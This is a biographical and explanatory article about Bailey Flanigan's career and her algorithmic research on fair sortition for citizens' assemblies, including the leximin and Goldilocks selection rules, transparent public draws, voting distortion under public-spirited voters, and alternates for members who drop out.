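# Bailey Flanigan's career and research on sortition and democratic participation

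## From bioengineering to a computer science doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

Bailey Flanigan uses methods from computer science and political science to study how members of the public can take a direct part in political decisions. She is an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a joint post in political science and in electrical engineering and computer science. Her best-known work is on sortition, choosing the members of a decision-making or advisory body by lottery instead of election. She designs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot, who study a public question, discuss it and make recommendations.

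Flanigan earned a bachelor's degree in bioengineering and a certificate in mathematics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to her faculty page at MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences. She worked in a laboratory on possible targets for cancer treatments and used computers to study the genetics of tumours. A short biography from the Hertz Foundation, a charity that later helped fund her doctorate, also mentions research on heart disease and on functional magnetic resonance imaging, which records brain activity.

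She found this work interesting. But, as she told Jarvis (2026) for the MIT News profile *Following the questions where they lead*, she came to worry that her science might at best serve "a small, relatively wealthy fraction of the world", while far more people suffered from diseases that were much easier to prevent. So she turned to public health and researched microfluidic devices, which move tiny amounts of liquid through narrow channels, for detecting HIV in places with few resources. After her degree she also worked in South Africa with the nonprofit Philani. *Bailey Flanigan*, a page by Siebel Scholars, a scholarship programme that later gave her an award, places her public health research there in the rural community of Zithulele.

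Flanigan was next drawn towards economics because better devices for poor clinics would not explain why the clinics were poor. In an earlier interview with Williams (2021), in *Fairer Democracy*, her emphasis was slightly different. She said she had begun to learn about sociology and politics during her engineering courses, and had concluded that many problems require knowledge from the humanities and from people on the ground as well as engineering. Both accounts are recollections given to institutions that funded or employed her, and such stories tend to become neater with time, but her activities as a student are consistent with them. She managed a team of engineers who designed and built a drinking-water system in rural Ecuador, and she was consulting scientist on a case for the Wisconsin Innocence Project, which seeks to exonerate wrongly convicted people. In her 2017 commencement address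 at the engineering school, she spoke about why scientists should lend their expertise to causes outside science.

She worked on the Innocence Project case with Steven Wright, a professor of law and creative writing at Wisconsin. She credits him with persuading her that she could aim for places like MIT or Harvard. The two heads of the scholarship office also had to press her to apply for the Goldwater Scholarship, an award for undergraduates who plan research careers in science, mathematics or engineering. She kept deleting their emails because she thought they were spam, but she eventually applied and won.

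Sources differ on where Flanigan worked in economics. Her own page, *Bailey Flanigan*, lists Yale, as do the Hertz Foundation and Siebel Scholars, which both describe a one-year research fellowship there. Jarvis instead describes her as a predoctoral research assistant in economics at Princeton, and omits Yale from a list of eight institutions where she has done research. None of the four sources mentions both universities.

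The discrepancy matters because Jarvis also places the turning point of Flanigan's career at Princeton. There Evita Nestoridi, a mathematician now at Stony Brook University, let her sit in on a course in real analysis, which rebuilds calculus from strict definitions and proofs. Flanigan already held a certificate in mathematics, yet she calls this class her "first real exposure to formal mathematics and proofs". Nestoridi convinced her that she could do mathematics at graduate level, and the following autumn she applied to doctoral programmes in computer science. Her own page lists computer science research at Drexel University among the posts she held between her two degrees.

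### The doctorate and the people she worked with

Flanigan chose Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. When the Hertz Foundation wrote its biography of her, she planned to work on theoretical and applied problems in algorithms, machine learning and game theory. She settled on social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Jarvis reports that the subject suited both her liking for technical research and her concern with "who gets what and why", a phrase she borrows from the economist Al Roth.

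Her adviser was Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist who works on fair division and on algorithms for collective decisions. He had just become interested in citizens' assemblies when Flanigan arrived. In 2020 he moved to Harvard, while she stayed enrolled at Carnegie Mellon. Their first paper on sortition, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), lists them at different universities. *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2024* (Gkatzelis and Hartline, 2024), a collection of profiles of researchers seeking academic posts, lists Procaccia, at Harvard, as her only adviser. She finished her doctorate that year.

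Three other people shared the early work on sortition. Anupam Gupta was a professor at Carnegie Mellon until 2023 and is now at New York University. He designs algorithms for decisions under uncertainty and for problems too hard to solve exactly. He was a co-author, and his own web page does not list Flanigan among his graduated doctoral students. Paul Gölz, a fellow student under Procaccia, finished in 2022 and now teaches at Cornell. He also worked on an algorithm that a large American resettlement agency uses to place refugees. Brett Hennig belonged to the Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit that recruits and runs citizens' assemblies, so he connected the group with people who had to fill panels on a deadline.

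Fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the United States National Science Foundation paid for the doctorate. Williams dates the Hertz award to 2019 and credits it with giving Flanigan the freedom to leave biomedical engineering for theoretical computer science. Flanigan became a Siebel Scholar in the class of 2024. She also received an honourable mention for the "Doing Good with Good OR" prize of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation.

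### CS-JEDI

Flanigan spent a good part of her time as a student on teaching. In August 2020 she and some fellow students informally surveyed others in the computer science department and collected about 40 anecdotes from about 25 people, including accounts of sexism, racism, homophobia and harassment by other students and sometimes by faculty. In response, 15 doctoral students spent more than 2,500 hours on CS-JEDI, a course on justice, equity, diversity and inclusion. Flanigan led its creation, and the department has required it of every new doctoral student since the autumn of 2021.

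*CS-JEDI* (Flanigan, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of the course they taught in spring 2022, which ran for six weeks and took under three hours a week. Each week had one central question, such as how a policy meant to be neutral can still perpetuate inequality. Each student worked alone to prepare one angle on the question, heard a guest lecture, compared notes with others who had prepared the same angle, and then joined a group whose members had prepared different ones. Doctoral students did most of the teaching, partly so that students would feel free to question what they were taught.

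The results were encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Of 34 students, 30 completed the evaluation, and the authors excluded two because they reported the largest loss of knowledge the scale allowed. Among the rest, only 30 percent would have chosen to take such a course, but 63 percent were glad they had taken it. The two excluded students had also complained about being forced to take part, and counting both as not glad would lower the 63 percent to about 59. Among international students, 44 percent felt able to be themselves in class, compared with 64 percent of students who described themselves as belonging to a marginalised group. Students rated their own progress, there was no comparison group, and the people who built the course also evaluated it. The authors did publish the less favourable results, and they planned to move the more difficult and more American material to later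 weeks.

Carnegie Mellon gave the whole team its Graduate Student Service Award in 2022, and SIGCSE, a conference on computer science education, gave the paper a Best Paper award in 2023. Flanigan has since put the teaching materials online for other universities to adapt, and the department had taught the course three more times by the time she last updated her *CS-JEDI Project* page.

The argument for making the course compulsory was that an optional course on diversity often attracts people who already know the subject and misses the students who might gain most. Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a similar problem of self-selection, but they have no power to make anyone attend.

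### Why a simple lottery fails

Sortition goes back to Athens in the fifth century BC. In its pure form, organisers draw a panel of *k* people at random from a population of *n*, so every person has the same chance, *k*/*n*, of a seat. A group that makes up a tenth of the population will on average make up a tenth of the panel, and a large panel will rarely stray far from that share. Organisers don't have to decide which groups matter, because the lottery treats all of them alike.

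Its appeal is partly a matter of trust, as Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) explain in *Mini-Public Selection*, a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center. Mini-publics are citizens' assemblies and similar small bodies meant to mirror a population. Members spend days hearing experts and debating with one another, and some change their minds, so their final view may differ from what an opinion poll would find. Outsiders will accept that view as what the public would think after proper study only if they believe that the members started as ordinary people. In Ireland, a recruiter for the national Citizens' Assembly found seven participants in 2017 and 2018 through personal contacts instead of the prescribed procedure, and activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations used the lapse to question whether it was biased. Recruiting by application has a different drawback. A panel on the regulation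 of artificial intelligence that admitted only people with technical knowledge would probably be too young and too educated, though older people and those with less schooling also have a stake.

Flanigan took up the subject for reasons that were more political than mathematical. She told Aupperlee (2021), in *CMU Computer Scientists Use Algorithm To Innovate Roots of Democracy*, that she wanted to address "inequalities in people's access to political power", and that sortition gives a more varied group direct influence while letting its members become informed.

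In practice organisers cannot draw a panel straight from the population. They invite thousands of people picked at random, then draw the panel from the pool of those who volunteer. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues put the usual share of willing people at 2 to 5 percent. In the United States, according to Williams, organisers report a rate below 5 percent, so 10,000 letters bring in a few hundred volunteers, who are likely to be richer and better educated than average. A plain lottery among the volunteers would carry this self-selection bias over into the panel.

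Organisers therefore set quotas, which are lower and upper limits on how many panel members may have a given feature, such as an age group, a level of education or an opinion on the panel's topic. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must contain between 19 and 21 women. Organisers usually set several quotas, and every panel must satisfy all of them.

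Quotas can give volunteers unequal chances of selection, as an example from the 2023 brief shows. Suppose 18 percent of a population is "not very concerned" about climate change, and the organisers of a 100-person panel want between 16 and 20 members who hold that view. If such people make up only 5 percent of the pool of volunteers, a plain lottery will seat about five of them. In a pool of 1,000, there would be 50 unconcerned volunteers, and at least 16 of them must get a seat, so their average chance of selection is at least 32 percent. The other 950 share at most 84 seats, so their average chance is below 9 percent. No selection method that meets the quota can avoid this gap, because it follows from the quota and the make-up of the pool.

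Quotas also don't protect every group. A panel can have the right number of women and of young people but hardly any young women. Organisers can add a quota for that combination, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and each added quota makes an acceptable panel harder to find.

Even an ordinary list of quotas is too complicated to satisfy by hand, so organisers relied on software. The usual programs filled the panel one person at a time, trying at each step to avoid breaking a quota later. They generally found a panel that met the quotas, but nobody controlled how they affected each volunteer's chance of selection, and some volunteers had almost none. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues set out to correct this.

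## Fair lotteries for citizens' assemblies, 2020 to 2021

Flanigan's first paper on sortition appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its goal was fairness to the whole population, including people who never volunteer. Invitations go out at random, but some people are more likely to volunteer than others, which creates self-selection bias. If one person is half as likely to volunteer as another, the lottery can compensate by giving that person twice the chance of being picked from the pool.

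Flanigan and colleagues write *q* for the chance that a given person volunteers when invited. If the organisers send *r* letters to a population of *n*, that person enters the pool with probability (*r*/*n*) × *q*. The lottery then gives each volunteer a selection probability, meaning a chance of ending up on the panel, in proportion to 1/*q*. It scales these probabilities so that they add up to *k*, the number of seats. Across the pool the values of 1/*q* add up to roughly *r*, because each of the *r* people invited contributes 1/*q* with probability *q*, which is 1 on average. A volunteer's selection probability is therefore about *k*/(*rq*), and the chance of getting all the way from the population to the panel is

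(*r*/*n*) × *q* × *k*/(*rq*) = *k*/*n*,

the same as in a pure lottery.

The main theorem shows that everyone's chance of selection is at least *k*/*n*, less an error that shrinks as the population grows, and that every panel also meets quotas set around each group's share of the population. It assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering and that the organisers know each person's chance. The number of letters, multiplied by the lowest such chance, must far exceed the number of seats, and every group with a quota must be large enough for its proportional share to be at least one seat. The method can still fail on an unlucky pool, but such pools become rare as the number of letters grows.

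Nobody knows a person's chance of volunteering, and organisers have no data on the people who ignored their letters. Flanigan and her co-authors estimated these chances by comparing the pool of volunteers with a general population survey. Their model multiplies a baseline chance by one factor for each of a person's features, such as age, education and region, which treats each feature as a separate possible reason to decline. They tested it on Climate Assembly UK, a 110-person panel that the Sortition Foundation recruited in 2020. The invitations reached about 60,000 people, and 1,715 volunteered. People who were highly educated, older, urban, male or non-white volunteered at higher rates. The lowest estimated chance of volunteering for anyone in the pool was 0.78 percent.

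In a simulated population of 60 million, the weighted lottery gave everyone a chance close to *k*/*n*. The Sortition Foundation's own program gave some people less than half of that and others 1.3 times as much. But the simulation treated the estimated chances as true, so it tested only the lottery. In the real pool, only four volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, too few for any lottery to fill the 6.5 seats that matched the group's share of the population. Flanigan and her coauthors left climate opinion out of their main analysis. They also conceded that most of the public would find it hard to check a statistical model that helped decide people's chances.

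### A lottery over whole panels

The method that organisers later adopted needs no such estimates. In their 2021 *Nature* paper, Flanigan and colleagues took the pool of volunteers and the organisers' quotas as given, and made the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. This aim is narrower, because the lottery is fair only among those who volunteered, and only the quotas correct for any skew in who volunteered.

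The older programs were unfair because of the order in which they filled seats. According to the Hertz Foundation, they started with people who had the rarest features that the quotas required. People whose features were all common in the pool were rarely needed. To check this, Flanigan and her coauthors gave each person a score by dividing each of their features' share of the pool by its share of the panel, then multiplying the results. In every dataset they studied, the people with the highest scores had some of the lowest chances of selection.

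Even if the people whom the older programs rarely selected volunteer more often than others, the difference can't be large enough to make their overall chance fair. In the median dataset, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest, so the people with the lowest chance would have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person. That is impossible when the usual acceptance rate is 2 to 5 percent.

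The choice of lottery affects each person's chance of selection, as a small example shows. Suppose the pool contains one young woman, one older man, three older women and three young men. The panel has two seats and needs one woman, one man, one young person and one older person. The young woman can serve only with the older man, which gives one valid panel. Any of the three older women can serve with any of the three young men, which gives nine more. If the organisers pick one of these ten panels with equal probability, the young woman and the older man each have a 10 percent chance of selection. The other six people each have a 30 percent chance because they are each on three panels. The organisers can instead pick the panel of the young woman and the older man with probability 1/4 and each of the other nine with probability 1/12. All eight people then have a 25 percent chance, since 3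 × 1/12 is also 1/4.

The quotas often make equal chances of selection impossible, as in the earlier example about climate opinion. If eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel with two seats for each group, both non-graduates must serve, while the graduates each have a 1/4 chance on average.

Flanigan and her coauthors therefore needed a rule for comparing unequal lotteries. They chose leximin, which makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, because near-zero chances were the worst fault of the older programs. In the example with the graduates, leximin gives each of the eight a chance of exactly 1/4, since any lottery that gave one of them more would give another less. Their approach also works with other measures of fairness, such as the geometric mean of everyone's chances.

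A real pool allows far too many panels to list. But fairness here depends only on each person's chance of being selected, and Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that a lottery over a small number of panels can produce the fairest set of chances. In the example with eight people, four panels are enough, each chosen with probability 1/4: the young woman with the older man, and each older woman with a different young man.

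The program finds such a set using column generation. It starts with a few panels and computes the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the valid panel that would improve fairness most, adds it to the set and recomputes the lottery. The program stops when that panel is already in the set, because no other lottery can then be fairer. No known method finds a valid panel quickly in every case, but standard optimisation software could solve the real cases. On a laptop, six of the ten test cases took under a minute and the largest took 67 minutes.

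Those ten cases came from six organisations in Europe and North America. The authors compared leximin with the program the Sortition Foundation had used before, which they chose because it was widely used and was the only older method with a complete official implementation. The table shows the lowest chance of selection that each method gave any volunteer. The equal chance is the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers. Figures for the older program are upper limits from 10,000 trial runs, while those for leximin are exact.

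| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance, older program | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
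| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% |

Under leximin, the volunteers least likely to be selected had between 26 and 65 percent of the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal. In the median case, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under the older program than anyone had under leximin. Leximin also reduced inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine cases. The coefficient barely changed for MASS LBP, whose quotas ruled out relatively few panels.

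Leximin puts less weight on the highest selection probabilities, and it often leaves some volunteers almost certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that this also gives people a reason to misreport their features.

### A draw the public can watch

When a computer prints the names of a panel, the public cannot check that volunteers had the chances of selection that the organisers claim. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia studied a remedy that practitioners had suggested. The organisers turn the fair lottery into a list of, say, 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and publish it without names. A panel with a probability of 5 percent appears 50 times. Lottery machines then draw the three digits of the winning number in public. An observer can work out a volunteer's chance by counting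 the panels that include that person.

Such a list changes people's chances slightly, because each panel's probability has to be a whole number of thousandths. Flanigan and her coauthors proved that a list of *m* panels can keep every volunteer's chance within *k*/*m* of its original value, where *k* is the panel size. For a 30-person panel and a list of 1,000, the bound allows a change of up to three percentage points, which is large when the lowest chance is about 5 percent.

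The actual losses were much smaller. On data from 11 assemblies, the best lists of 1,000 panels lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.21 percentage points, while two simpler rounding methods lowered it by up to 0.91 points. The 0.91-point loss came from the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, where the smallest chance was 2.6 percent before rounding and fell by about a third. Organisers who find this loss too large can draw a fourth digit, which makes the list ten times longer and the guaranteed limit on the error ten times smaller.

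### Adoption

The nonprofit Of By For had already tried a public draw in 2020, with the researchers' help, for the Citizens' Panel on COVID-19 in Michigan. While the lottery machines ran, each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. The 30 residents chosen that autumn wrote 12 recommendations and, Aupperlee reports, offered them to local, state and national policymakers. The organisers of the Washington Climate Assembly also used the group's algorithm to select 80 Washington State residents, who met online the following winter and sent their proposals to the state legislature.

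By August 2021 organisers had used leximin for more than 40 assemblies. Aupperlee lists users in Denmark, Germany, Belgium, Britain and the United States. The *Nature* paper attributes more than 40 panels to the Sortition Foundation alone by June 2021, so the total was probably higher. Flanigan and her co-authors added leximin to the foundation's open-source software and put it on Panelot, a free website where anyone can run the selection without installing anything.

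Use of the site has grown since. In 2024 and 2025, people used Panelot on 294 different days to draw 1,071 assemblies, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). The article also says that the main international databases have documented well over a thousand mini-publics in total over several decades, so some of the 1,071 draws were probably trials or repeats, and the number of assemblies that met may be much lower.

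### Fair chances and representative panels

Giving volunteers fair chances of selection does not guarantee that a panel resembles the public. A blogger raised this on Equality by Lot ten days after the *Nature* paper came out, in *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021). The blogger argued that the pool of volunteers is usually very unrepresentative and that organisers use quotas to "supposedly" compensate.

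Paolo Spada and the writer of the blog DemocracySpot have developed the objection at length. Most mini-publics have about 70 members or fewer. Suppose organisers care about ethnicity, age, income and region, each with five equal groups, and about gender, with two. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from each. Many of those invited also refuse. Even for the 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which did unusually well, only 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted agreed to enter the pool. Organisers also cannot use pollsters' margins of error, because assembly members change their minds as they talk.

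The method in Flanigan's 2020 paper gives everyone in the population a near-equal chance of selection, so every group gets its proportional share of seats on average, even if no quota protects it. But even in a pure lottery, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would be missing from about two in three panels of 40 people. The method that organisers use equalises chances only within the pool of volunteers, so it doesn't guarantee proportional shares even on average. In the one dataset where Flanigan and her coauthors checked combinations of features for their *Nature* paper, leximin and the older program represented them about equally well.

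Spada and his co-author still support sortition, but on the grounds that a lottery is a fair way to leave people out and stops organised minorities from taking over. They point to an online forum in which the Obama White House let the public vote on questions for the president. After a campaign by a group that wanted to legalise marijuana, seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalisation. In a later article for the *Journal of Sortition*, the two propose combining several mini-publics and basing their legitimacy on inclusion and on preventing such domination. Flanigan's results concern how fairly a lottery distributes seats, so they fit this defence of sortition better than the claim that a panel is representative of the nation.

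Some of Flanigan's collaborators have examined representation separately from fairness. *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (Ebadian, Kehne, Procaccia and colleagues, 2022) points out that a uniform lottery is perfectly fair by definition, but that a separate argument is needed to show it is representative. The paper treats people as points in a space, where distance measures how different they are, and defines how poorly a given panel represents each person. This makes it possible to study representation without first sorting people into quota groups.

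Many lotteries give people the same chances, and column generation finds one that contains few panels. In the four-panel solution to the example above, each older woman always serves with the same young man. Flanigan and Volić accept that this may be undesirable because it makes the process less random. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose maximising entropy, a measure of how widely a lottery spreads its probability. If quotas are the only constraint, this means drawing uniformly from all valid panels. That can be explained simply as picking people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel meets them. The program reaches the same result much faster.

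The uniform draw makes chances less equal, as the 10 and 30 percent in the example suggest. On 47 real assemblies that all the methods could handle, the lowest chance averaged 3.4 percent under the uniform draw, 8.0 percent under leximin and 2.1 percent under the older program. But the uniform draw produced more varied panels. The authors also removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often panels would meet the missing quotas by luck. In many cases, leximin's lotteries contained too few panels to have any chance of doing so.

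Organisers may be able to pursue both aims. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version that aims to give each person the same chance of selection as leximin does, while spreading the probability across panels as widely as those chances permit, like the lottery in the example that gives all eight people 25 percent and uses all ten panels. It produced panels with about 10 percent more distinct combinations of features than leximin's usual lottery. But it is slow and finished within the time limit on only 48 of 86 real assemblies, while the plain uniform draw worked on 78. De Azevedo and Gölz plan to offer the uniform draw on Panelot as an alternative to leximin, and they thank Flanigan for helping to build it into the site.

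## Voting, manipulation and dropouts, 2022 to 2025

By her last years at Carnegie Mellon, Flanigan's research went beyond how to select participants. Her job-market profile in the collection by Gkatzelis and Hartline lists three questions about deliberative processes, in which people reason together about a political decision. It asks how organisers should select participants, what it means for a process to be representative, and why and when deliberation improves democratic outcomes. She had approached the first question mainly through algorithms. For the other two, she changed the standard mathematical models of voting and drew on social science.

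The profile gives her thesis the working title *Supporting Better Direct Democracy via Social Choice, Social Science, and Algorithms*. A computer science bibliography lists the finished thesis, dated 2024, as *Expanding our Participatory Democracy Toolkit using Algorithms, Social Choice, and Social Science*.

By then Flanigan had already accepted a joint post at MIT, starting in 2025, which Procaccia (2024) announced on 11 March 2024 in *Bailey Flanigan to Join MIT*. She spent the year in between at Harvard on a postdoctoral fellowship from the university's Data Science Initiative. According to her entry for Rising Stars, an MIT programme for early-career researchers, her host was Archon Fung of the Ash Center, which had published her 2023 policy brief.

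### Voting with the common good in mind

A ballot that ranks the options shows what each voter prefers, but not how much the outcome matters to them. Suppose 51 of 100 voters each gain 0.01 from option A and nothing from option B, while the other 49 each gain 1 from B and nothing from A. A majority vote picks A, for a total benefit of 0.51. B would have brought 49, about 96 times as much. This ratio has no upper limit, because the majority's gain from A could be arbitrarily small.

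In social choice, a voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the total benefit of the best option and that of the option the rule picks. Any rule that uses only rankings and leaves nothing to chance has unlimited distortion without further assumptions about the voters. Earlier researchers usually restricted the benefits, for instance by assuming that each voter's benefits from all the options add up to 1, so that nobody has much more at stake than anyone else. In *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) put no limits on the benefits and instead changed the assumption about how people vote.

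In their model each voter has a level of public spirit, γ, between 0 and 1. The voter ranks the options by

(1 − γ) × own benefit + γ × average benefit to all voters.

A voter with γ = 0 is purely self-interested, as in the standard model. In the example, the average benefit is 0.0051 for A and 0.49 for B. A member of the majority therefore values A at (1 − γ) × 0.01 + γ × 0.0051, and B at γ × 0.49. Once γ exceeds about 2 percent, the majority switches to B, which wins unanimously.

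The central lemma explains why a small amount of public spirit helps. If a public-spirited voter ranks A above B although B is far better for people on average, that voter must personally gain a good deal from A. This gain is part of A's total benefit, so A can't be worthless if many voters prefer it. When every voter has public spirit of at least γ and a share *s* of them rank A above B,

total benefit of B / total benefit of A ≤ (1 − γ)/γ × 1/*s* + 1.

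With γ at 2 percent and *s* at 51 percent, the limit is about 97, so the example is very close to the worst case. The limit falls to about 19 when γ is 10 percent and to about 3 when γ is 50 percent.

When there are more than two options, the guarantee depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins, so with *m* options, one can win with the support of barely more than one voter in *m*, even if everyone else ranks it last. Distortion can then reach *m*(1 − γ)/γ + 1, which grows with the number of options. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Its winner either beats or ties the best option head to head, or beats or ties a third option that itself beats or ties the best one. The lemma therefore applies at most twice, each time with at least half the voters, and distortion cannot exceed (2(1 − γ)/γ + 1)², however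 many options there are.

If γ is 50 percent, Copeland's limit on distortion is 9. Plurality's limit is 21 with 20 options but only 6 with five, so Copeland is not always the safer choice. These limits become very weak when public spirit is low, and Copeland's limit rises to 9,801 if γ is 2 percent. Under veto, which elects the option that the fewest voters rank last, distortion has no limit even among public-spirited voters.

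If public spirit rises equally among all voters, the worst case never gets worse under any voting rule, but the result of a particular election may. Suppose A is winning and brings the greatest total benefit, followed by B and then C. Greater public spirit may lead voters to move B above C without changing A's position, and under some rules B then overtakes A. Flanigan and colleagues proved that, with three or more options, such a reversal can happen under every rule that lets no single voter dictate the result and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other one.

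The model also assumes that voters know how each option affects everyone else, but the authors showed that the guarantees weaken only gradually if voters misjudge the benefits by a limited factor. Copeland's distortion stays bounded even if almost half of the voters have no public spirit. The authors left open what happens when some voters lie strategically while others vote for the common good.

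Flanigan and her co-authors infer from these results that deliberation could lead to better election outcomes. Discussion may teach voters how a decision affects other people and make them give those effects more weight. Even if people can learn which option brings the most benefit, they argue, the organisers should not simply choose it themselves, because in a democracy it is up to voters to decide how much the common good should count.

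The paper assumes that deliberation raises public spirit, an empirical claim that its proofs do not establish, and cites three earlier studies in support. Rui Wang and colleagues (2020) found that deliberation can increase public-spiritedness, Gastil and colleagues (2010) found more egalitarian values, and Grönlund and colleagues (2017) found more empathy for members of other social groups. Flanigan and her co-authors call for further experiments on how public spirit changes as people deliberate. These would have to look beyond averages, because the limits depend on the least public-spirited voters, apart from a minority with none. They would also have to address scale, since an assembly of 100 people does not change the rest of the electorate. In her job-market profile, Flanigan wrote that organisers were already using this line of work in live deliberations, including a town hall meant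 to guide the reform of Chile's constitution.

Flanigan, Mark Bedaywi, Mohamad Latifian and Nisarg Shah later extended the study of public spirit to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Her *Publications* page lists a paper with Procaccia and Wang on voters' stakes, meaning how much a decision affects each person. The paper seems to fall under her second question, on representation. By 2024 she was working with political scientists to build her answers to that question into Prytaneum, a deliberation platform at the University of California, Riverside.

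### Volunteers who lie

Quotas for selecting participants rely on what volunteers report about themselves, and organisers can't easily check someone's level of education or opinion on climate change. A volunteer who lies might improve their own chance of selection, reduce someone else's, or win more seats for their group. In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), Flanigan, Liang and colleagues showed that leximin is highly vulnerable to such lies.

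The weakness comes from leximin's focus on the lowest chances, which can push other people's chances very high. Suppose a panel of 20 must have ten graduates and ten non-graduates, and also ten people who are worried about climate change and ten who are not. Of the 800 volunteers, 400 are worried graduates, 200 are worried non-graduates, 199 are unworried graduates, and one is an unworried non-graduate. To meet the quotas, the panel must have as many unworried non-graduates as worried graduates, so a worried graduate can get a seat only alongside that one person. Leximin puts that person on every panel, which gives each worried graduate a 1 in 400 chance.

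If one worried graduate claims to be an unworried non-graduate, the pool appears to contain two such people. Leximin then puts both on every panel, which raises the liar's chance of selection from 0.25 percent to 100 percent.

Flanigan and her colleagues proposed rules that penalise high chances of selection. These rules minimise an *Lp* norm, which adds up the *p*-th powers of everyone's chances and takes the *p*-th root. The larger *p* is, the more the highest chances count. With *n* volunteers, the most a volunteer can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^(1 − 1/*p*). If *p* is 2, having four times as many volunteers roughly halves this limit. As *p* grows, the rate approaches 1/*n*, which is the best possible. The rule also approaches minimax, which makes the highest chance as low as it can be. Experiments on eight real datasets agreed with the theory.

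But minimax ignores the people at the bottom, and on real data it often gives many volunteers no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan looked for a compromise in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. Their rule, Goldilocks, minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

The first term grows when someone's chance is too high, and the second grows when someone's chance is too low. The table applies the three rules to the example, a variation on one of theirs.

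| Rule | The unworried non-graduate | Each worried graduate | A worried graduate who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Minimax | 5% | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Goldilocks | 50% | 0.125% | 35% |

Under Goldilocks, the lowest chance of selection is half what it is under leximin, and volunteers can still gain a lot by lying. No rule can both keep the lowest chance high and limit the gain from lying in a pool like this, where the quotas make the chances of 400 people depend on that of one. The guarantees are better when every combination of features in the pool has many members. Then, if *c* volunteers in a pool of *n* are willing to lie, even together, none of them can gain more than an amount proportional to √*c*/*n* under Goldilocks, while under leximin the gain can be proportional to *c*/*n*. If a tenth of all volunteers lie, enlarging the pool may not reduce the possible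 gain under leximin, but it still does under Goldilocks. Organisers can enlarge the pool by sending out more letters.

On nine real pools, Goldilocks did better than its theoretical guarantees. In seven, its lowest and highest selection chances were both within 10 percent of the best any rule could achieve. Four of the nine pools were a weaker test, because their quotas force someone onto every panel, which makes the highest chance the same under every rule. In three of the other five, Goldilocks came within 10 percent on both measures. In the least favourable of the five, its lowest chance was 70 percent of the best possible, and its highest was 1.38 times the minimum possible, compared with 3.5 times for Leximin. When Baharav and Flanigan loosened the quotas by removing features one at a time, Goldilocks stayed close to the best possible on both measures.

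They also simulated a lone liar who claims, for each feature, the value that the pool most lacks. In two pools where the quotas did not force anyone's selection, this person gained far less under Goldilocks than under maximin, a simpler version of leximin that considers only the lowest chance of selection. This test is probably closer to real behaviour than the coordinated groups in the proofs. Organisers told the authors that liars usually seem to act alone and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups when this is hard to verify.

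Goldilocks also works with the public draw from a published list of panels. Converting its lotteries into lists of 1,000 panels left the highest and lowest chances of selection almost unchanged.

### When members drop out

A panel chosen by a fair lottery can be balanced when it is drawn but unbalanced by the time it meets. Months often pass between the draw and the first session, and some members withdraw late or don't turn up. Flanigan identified this as an open problem in 2021. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates across three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often, so dropouts tend to undo the balance the quotas are meant to create.

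Organisers have to pick replacements before they know who will leave. Some choose an entire second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add extra members from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues, among them Flanigan and Procaccia, wanted to choose fewer alternates and choose them better.

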